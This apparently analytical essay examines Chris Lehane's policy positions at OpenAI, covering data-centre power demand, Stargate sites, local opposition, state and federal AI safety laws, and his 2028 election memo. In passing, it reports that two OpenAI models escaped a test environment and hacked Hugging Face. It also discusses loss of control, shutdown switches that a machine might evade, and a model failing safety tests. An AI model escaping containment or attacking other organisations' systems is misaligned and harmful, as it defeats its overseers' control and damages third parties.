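Lehane told Albergotti that a "pretty fair estimate" of the electricity American computing would need by 2030 was 50 gigawatts, far more than any one company could provide. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Constant demand of 50 gigawatts would come to 438 terawatt-hours a year (50 × 8,760 hours), about a tenth of the roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours that American power stations generate. Data centres seldom run at full load, and at 70 per cent they would use about 307 terawatt-hours, or 7 per cent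 of American generation.

Lehane did not say whether the 50 gigawatts included existing data centres. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, a December 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. Lehane's estimate is within that range if it included existing data centres. If it covered only new demand, the total share would be about 11 per cent at 70 per cent load, also within the range, or 14 per cent at full load, which is above it. However, his estimate was for 2030, two years later than the laboratory's projection.

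Developers' plans have since made his number look less extravagant. According to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter, data centres in Texas alone hold permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power. Developers may never build some of those plants, and each site needs spare engines, so the permits overstate eventual demand.

Lehane had three proposals for supplying the power:

- **AI economic zones.** In these areas, government would fast-track ways of bringing energy online. He compared the effort to the building of the interstate highways under Eisenhower.
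- **A national policy on transmission lines.** Power often has to cross several states to reach a data centre, and each of them can hold up the line.
- **Compute for the public good.** Part of the new computing capacity would go to states or localities, as an incentive for them to take part.

In a letter of 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Lehane (2025) asked for much more than he had a year earlier. He called for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity every year, to cover ordinary demand and the replacement of retiring plants as well as AI. He warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 while the US added 51. (He put the American figure at 12 per cent, apparently of world growth, but 51 is 12 per cent of China's 429.) The gap is real, but capacity measures it only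 roughly, because solar farms produce nothing at night and data centres run around the clock.

In the letter, Lehane also turned the transmission idea into specific requests. He cited the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years to complete, and asked for federal loans for new lines, rules for sharing their cost between regions, and more power for the federal energy regulator to approve routes that states block. He proposed letting large users connect sooner if they agreed to cut their consumption when the grid is strained, as Texas does. He also sought faster environmental reviews, a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials, and money to train electricians and other tradespeople. He wrote that OpenAI's building plans alone would need, over five years, the equivalent of a fifth of the existing workforce in some skilled trades.

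OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in this argument. If America must lead in AI and OpenAI is among the leaders, then anything that speeds up OpenAI's construction becomes a matter of national security. Lehane asked, for instance, for an existing tax credit for chip factories to cover AI servers and AI data centres, which would directly lower the cost of facilities OpenAI uses. He argued that the benefits would spread beyond OpenAI, citing an internal company analysis in which the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure adds more than 5 per cent to GDP growth over three years. He also argued that a larger grid would make energy cheaper for everyone.

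Lehane could be right about these proposals even though he has a stake in them, but some depend more than others on trusting him. New transmission lines would be useful to factories, households and wind farms even if demand for AI collapsed. A tax credit for data centres would mostly benefit the companies that build and rent them, and Lehane's main evidence that others would benefit too came from OpenAI itself.

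### Where Stargate stands

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan to secure 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. By the time of Lehane's October letter, Stargate had six sites, with nearly 7 gigawatts planned and over $400 billion of investment expected within three years. On 29 April, OpenAI reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed 10 gigawatts, with more than 3 added in the previous 90 days.

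These gigawatts have been secured, mostly through agreements with partners, but much of the capacity is still planned or under construction. The largest addition came in August, when OpenAI (2026) agreed to take about 8 gigawatts at the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, the developer, will own the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. The full project will take until 2032 and still depends on permits and financing.

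Thomas reports that construction is well under way in Shackelford County, Texas, where the state has just permitted a plant with 620 gas engines. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* also lists that site as under construction.

| Site | Main partner | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, which runs the cloud service | Operating; OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers, the builder | Under construction; permit for 2.6 GW of on-site gas power |
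| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle, which owns the chips | Under construction |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, the owner and operator | First 0.8 GW due in 2028 |

The private sector has so far found the money and the sites without most of what Lehane asked for, although the Ohio project uses federal land. Elections may now be a bigger obstacle than funding. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, promised during her campaign to pause data-centre permits until the state has new safeguards.

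### Bills, land and the midterms

Lehane presents building data centres as a national benefit, but the people who live near them bear many of the burdens. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. It also cites a Pew survey from the summer in which 54 per cent thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January.

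Opposition to data centres comes from both parties. Vivek Ramaswamy, Ohio's Republican nominee for governor, called for a moratorium on construction and, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026), complained of rising bills, noise, pollution and the lack of clear economic benefits. His Democratic opponent had already proposed a conditional moratorium. Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a moratorium and that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez backs a bill for a national pause.

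OpenAI has responded mainly with financial promises. In January 2026 it pledged to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) noted that Microsoft had made a similar pledge the week before. In its June agenda, OpenAI supported special tariffs that make very large users pay the extra costs they create.

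OpenAI went further on 5 November, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data centres. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that OpenAI promised financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancels a project, and said it would cut its power use when the grid is strained. It also said it would publish building plans and noise forecasts before construction, stop asking local officials for broad secrecy agreements, and set out the terms for each site in a public "local compact". It wants laws that hold its competitors to some of the same rules. OpenAI says it made the plans before the vote, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. The January pledge makes that believable, at least for electricity costs.

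The promise to pay has two weaknesses. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), the November version covers only future campuses, and only those that OpenAI owns and operates, while partners own or run much of the computing capacity it uses. In Ohio, OpenAI has addressed this separately by announcing that SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines.

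The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a data centre can pay its whole electricity bill and still raise everyone else's, because prices in a shared market go up when demand grows faster than supply. Using less power at peak times helps, and so does building new plants if they start running in time. In Ohio, the first 800 megawatts will rely largely on the local utility's existing infrastructure, and the new gas plants are for later stages.

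OpenAI can point out that the Ohio campus reuses an old industrial site. It expects 35,000 construction jobs there but only 2,500 long-term ones. It is also giving Ohio's college students up to $84 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool. The credits only loosely resemble Lehane's idea of compute for the public good, because they are for an OpenAI product and give the state no computing capacity to use as it likes.

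### The Iraq comparison

Lehane returned to data centres in his November 2026 essay on the 2028 election, writing that they had become "naturally and by design" a proxy for worries about the cost of living, corporate power and communities' loss of control (Lehane, 2026). By early October, one in five advertisements by Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centres. His claim that this was partly "by design" has some support. The House Democrats' super PAC planned to cast data-centre developers as a "reviled villain" while taking millions from the industry, according to *House Dems’ Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money* (Shaw, 2026).

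According to Stanciuc, Lehane also noted that the vast majority of the critical Democratic advertisements in October ran in a few states, mainly Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas, where companies are planning and building data centres. He could read this as a sign that the anger is local and may not last. But it also suggests that people object most where there is an actual data centre, which makes their opposition less of a proxy for other concerns. Three of those states also had Senate elections, so campaigns had other reasons to advertise there.

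He then imagined an early Democratic event in the 2028 race at which the candidates are asked to raise their hands if they support a moratorium. In his scenario, the US could lose its lead to China six months later for lack of compute. He wrote that raising a hand could be the 2028 equivalent of voting in 2002 to authorise the Iraq war. Democrats who voted for that war when it was popular, including Hillary Clinton, were hurt by that vote in later primaries.

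The comparison is reasonable as a warning about how popular positions age, but its timing is a problem if it is meant as a prediction. The senators of 2002 authorised a war, whereas candidates raising their hands would authorise nothing. Data centres also take years to build. OpenAI signed up for the Ohio campus in August 2026 and expects its first power in 2028, so a moratorium would do most of its damage to American compute well after six months. In any case, Axios found only two likely candidates, Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who had expressed any support for a pause.

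Lehane added that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese Communist Party influence operations in the US spreading the claim that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. OpenAI published its evidence in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). It had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese, hid their location, posed as Americans and asked for comments and comic strips in English. Probably fake accounts on X then posted the results next to links to real news stories about electricity prices.

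That is good evidence that an operation existed, although outsiders cannot inspect the ChatGPT logs behind it. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial-level government clients. That is a more distant link to the party than Lehane's wording suggests. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity and did not claim that public opinion had shifted. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did not appear to have worked.

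Alethea, a threat-intelligence company, also tracked Russian, Chinese and Iranian material about data centres in the first half of 2026, but told Richards (2026) that it had not tried to measure the material's impact. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards found that nearly all of Alethea's examples translated or reposted real American journalism and research. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned 40,000-acre data-centre project in Utah, had gone much further, calling the organisers of local protests proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation suit.

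Propaganda can matter by changing what people talk about, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two Clemson University researchers discuss Russian campaigns with this aim. Such campaigns still need an audience, and the posts OpenAI found had hardly any. The bills, noise and secrecy that OpenAI's own pledges address are a simpler explanation for Americans' opposition to data centres.

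## Lehane's positions on regulation and AI risk

OpenAI has changed its position on how governments should restrain AI more than on how they should help build it. In 2023 it proposed licences for AI developers. In March 2025 it wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and by September 2026 Lehane was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

### From licences to preemption

The licences Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 would have been a strong form of control, because officials can refuse or revoke a licence. Lapowsky notes that Altman has since backed away from the idea.

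In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered only the most expensive models. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow the AI economy and that Congress should handle the issue. The company reportedly paused plans for new San Francisco offices while pressing Governor Newsom to veto the bill.

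In a reply that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Wiener said he would also prefer Congress to act but doubted that it would. He said that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Washington, and that OpenAI was objecting to safety evaluations it had repeatedly promised to carry out. Newsom vetoed the bill.

OpenAI says it took that position before Lehane ran policy, but he signed its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, which offered voluntary cooperation with federal testers in return for preemption of state rules. A news report on the submission, *Openai trump proposal regulation*, found "any notion of how AI should be governed" strikingly absent. This weakens OpenAI's earlier argument that AI safety was a matter for Congress, because the company proposed no binding safety rules to replace the state ones.

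### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties.

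While the bill was pending, Lehane wrote to Newsom asking that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it already had a voluntary agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. OpenAI would therefore have met California's requirements without doing anything more for California.

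Lehane argued that duplicate rules would slow American companies in their competition with China, and that a state can't run tests that need classified information. The second point is true, but SB 53 required companies to publish and report information, and did not require the state to test anything.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it in September 2025. Lehane then wrote that the company had "worked to improve SB 53", which made Nathan Calvin of Encode laugh out loud. Calvin's reaction is understandable, because the change Lehane asked for in writing would have excused OpenAI from most of the law. The final text contains a narrow version of the idea, which lets state officials accept an equivalent federal rule in place of California's own incident reports. Axios also credits OpenAI with influencing the California and New York laws. It is fair to say that OpenAI influenced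 SB 53, but hard to argue that it improved the bill unless uniformity is the main thing a safety law should achieve.

In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model, but OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul removed that ban, rewrote the bill to be substantially similar to SB 53, and signed it in December. Lehane praised her for harmonising the two laws and wrote on LinkedIn that regulating AI properly was "a game of chess, not checkers".

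### Reverse federalism

With two large states aligned, Lehane had a model for the rest. In what he calls reverse federalism, large states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually adopts it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane wrote that each state should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Illinois had just added the audit requirement in SB 315. He warned states against "policy creep" beyond this list and against highly technical reviews, which he wanted to leave to federal experts.

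Calvin wrote that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me", and he is largely right, because states have often tried out laws that Congress later copied. The more distinctive part of OpenAI's plan is its request that Congress preempt state laws on the same risks once a full federal framework exists. OpenAI made this request in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, and repeated it in its policy agenda the next day.

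The blueprint proposes much more regulation than the 2025 submission did. Companies would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, including loss of control, and hire outside auditors every year. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. But it could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days after the blueprint, under which the government could block or reverse a release.

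In July, two OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the hack. On 21 August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor such models for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, and strengthen their own security throughout development. OpenAI's June blueprint had asked for incident reports only on deployed models, so the company had moved beyond its own proposal in under three months.

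Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rules like these could become a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the monitoring. OpenAI had used the same argument against state rules a year earlier. The objection is weak for now because SB 53 exempts small companies, but it would be stronger if legislators lowered the threshold. The timing is a better reason for scepticism, since California's legislative session had only days left and the amendment had little chance of passing that year.

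On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. They would apply to the "handful" of companies with the most capable models. He also endorsed four California bills, and acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to back some of them before:

- **SB 813** sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
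- **AB 1405** regulates AI auditors.
- **SB 1119** requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
- **AB 1864** makes companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that leading AI companies already do everything on OpenAI's list. That is harsh on the federal proposals, since a legal duty would prevent companies from dropping these voluntary practices. Still, the bills OpenAI endorsed would burden it less than they might seem to. Three of the four mainly regulate assessors, auditors and DNA companies, and only the children's bill puts substantial new duties on OpenAI itself.

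### Whether the positions are consistent

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that the positions are consistent once you look at "who holds the pen". On this reading, OpenAI has always wanted a single standard that it helped to write, and will use whichever level of government is most likely to provide one. This explains the appeal to Congress in 2024, the letter to Newsom, the praise for Hochul and the demand for preemption. It also explains how Lehane could promote state laws while Leading the Future campaigned for a national framework to override them.

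The other explanation is that OpenAI came to accept binding rules because its models became more dangerous. Lehane says this himself, attributing his change of mind on the California bills to "the recent jump in capabilities." The August request supports his explanation, because it would have required monitoring for the kind of incident that had just embarrassed the company.

Both readings are partly right. The preference for one national standard has hardly changed since 2024, but the proposed standard has gone from voluntary to mandatory. A harder test is whether OpenAI would let anyone else stop it from releasing a model.

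| Proposal | Binding? | Could it stop a release? | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licences, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Proposed, later walked back |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Opposed |
| Federal submission, March 2025 | No | No | Proposed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | No | Supported after signature |
| RAISE Act as rewritten, 2025 | Yes | No | Supported |
| Federal blueprint, June 2026 | Yes | No | Proposed |
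| Pause mechanism, August 2026 | Yes | Depends who controls it | Lehane supports it |

The position in the last row could be a real change. Lehane told the Guardian in August that a national law should include a way to pause development, and in September he wrote that governments should set shared safety thresholds for slowing or stopping it. If officials could enforce such a pause, OpenAI would have given up the main protection that its June blueprint kept for developers. Little would change if companies could decide for themselves whether to pause.

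Critics have reason to wait for the details of the regulation that AI companies are now asking for. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that "you can’t complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some of these companies had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

### What Lehane says about risk

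Lehane's early comments on AI risk were mostly about the company's reputation. In October 2024 Albergotti asked him about critics who said executives were leaving because Altman did not care about safety. Lehane answered that OpenAI had grown from about 700 people to almost 2,000 in a year, so the "exodus" was inward. He said weekly users had grown from under a million to 250 million, and that there was "a scoreboard dimension to this". The figure of under a million must be a slip, since Altman had announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023. Lehane also said OpenAI had released its products responsibly, and compared the turmoil to the early days of electricity.

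OpenAI could hire quickly and still lose the employees most worried about safety. Brundage left that same month, writing that limits on what he could publish "have become too much". Tom Cunningham, an economist, later left over concerns that OpenAI's economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the team's "rigorous analysis" and said Lehane believes the company must be "first to truth" and offer solutions.

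In January 2026, while meeting foreign leaders at Davos, Lehane published an "AI populist" agenda about sharing the benefits of AI. It calls AI "a basic right" and says the gains should go to "working people" while America stays ahead of China.

Lehane addressed the pessimists in April, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, quotes him as saying that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He described one extreme group that expects everyone to live by the beach and paint watercolours, and another, the "doomers", that has "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He said the industry's job was to explain why AI would be good for people and their families.

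It is reasonable to ask people to speak carefully after an attack on someone's home. But Lehane's description of the doomers misses their argument, which is about what a very capable machine might do if nobody can control it. People can think well of humanity and still worry about that. OpenAI publicly expressed the same worry in 2023, when it set up a team to work on the problem and warned that failure might "lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*).

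OpenAI took the danger more seriously in its proposals that spring than Lehane did in his remarks. Its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested "model-containment playbooks", or plans for dealing with a dangerous model that is no longer contained. The June agenda also raised ideas for addressing the economic disruption, including public wealth funds, tax changes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, but it presented these as things to consider rather than firm commitments.

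Lehane's tone changed after the Hugging Face hack. He told the Guardian to expect "ongoing, persistent" attacks from AI systems, partly because open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. His September article is his most detailed statement on losing control of AI. In it, he defined misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent, and said that this requires neither consciousness nor malice. He also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human help. He wrote that OpenAI should not pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", and that if safety requires slower progress, safety should come first.

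That is a serious position, and far from the scoreboard of 2024. But in the article he doesn't mention extinction or say how likely he thinks a loss of control is. These omissions matter because readers can't judge whether audits and incident reports are enough without knowing how bad the worst case might be. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* had similarly criticized the June document as "not exactly leveling with you about the full scope of the problem", but judged it much better than expected.

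### The 2028 essay

In his November memo, "2028: The AI Election", Lehane tries to turn these views into a programme for presidential candidates. A person familiar with the memo said it went to about six possible candidates, several members of Congress and other political figures, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI喊话2028美大选候选人* (2026). OpenAI's newsletter republished the memo as a personal essay in *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026).

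The essay compares 2028 with 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered the New Deal as an alternative to both a failing status quo and authoritarian movements abroad. Lehane's "third path" is meant to be a similar alternative for AI. He wants candidates to promise that people will use AI to regain control over their lives, rather than propose a compromise between unlimited acceleration and elite control.

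Lehane asks candidates five questions, which Stanciuc lists as safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and the race with China. *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, includes some of his own answers. On safety, he wants mandatory standards, independent evaluations, public oversight and the ability to restrict AI systems or shut them down automatically. On tax, he suggests incentives for learning AI skills and new forms of worker ownership and profit-sharing. He also warns that keeping AI out of classrooms would disadvantage poorer and rural children.

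*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes "speed limits" as mandatory safeguards for the most powerful AI systems, which would let humans "keep their hands on the wheel". The term is looser than a cap on how fast AI may advance, because a safeguard slows development only if a company that fails to meet it has to stop.

Lehane writes that AI is "a machine, not a person", with no soul or feelings, and that human judgment must remain paramount. He cites a poll in which 81 per cent of voters said that AI could not have a soul. Whether AI has a soul has little to do with keeping it under control, though the poll may settle how voters feel about rights for AI. As Lehane himself wrote in his September article, a model can act against its developers' wishes without being conscious. He wants people to stay in charge "even as machines exceed human capabilities", which is the hard part,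 and shutdown switches only help if the machine can't get around them.

In the essay, Lehane also treats fear of AI as largely learned from others. He writes that science fiction "conditioned us to worry about machines replacing people", and he predicts that by 2028 more voters will have direct experience of AI instead of opinions shaped by what others told them to fear. But some of the most worried people work at AI companies and know the technology better than almost any voter.

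Lehane's polling deserves some caution because he attributes it only to "polling I've seen" and "polling I've done", and gives no sample sizes or question wording with the results. In those results, 53 per cent want development to continue with stronger safeguards and 24 per cent want a pause, so 77 per cent want more restraint than there is now. This supports regulation more than it supports the industry, and Lehane could fairly say that his speed limits respond to it.

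Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TechCrunch that Lehane's safety positions were disingenuous, given OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its attempt to limit state regulation in 2025. She also objected to the New Deal comparison, because the original used state power for the public, while a private company wrote this version to promote policies that benefit it. Her account of OpenAI's past positions is accurate, but it doesn't show that Lehane's current proposals are insincere, and OpenAI has since backed several state laws.

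### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that his colleagues work hard and try to make good choices, but that OpenAI doesn't take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but he thought this was no longer safe, pointing to its failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

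OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI had shelved the launch of a version of its Astra model that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which was some evidence for the latter claim.

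Lehane had written three weeks earlier that OpenAI would slow or stop when a risk was unacceptable, and the Astra decision fits that promise. But OpenAI set the tests and judged the result itself. A nuclear operator needs a regulator's licence before it can start a reactor. Altman once proposed a similar requirement for AI developers, but OpenAI's June blueprint would give CAISI no comparable power.
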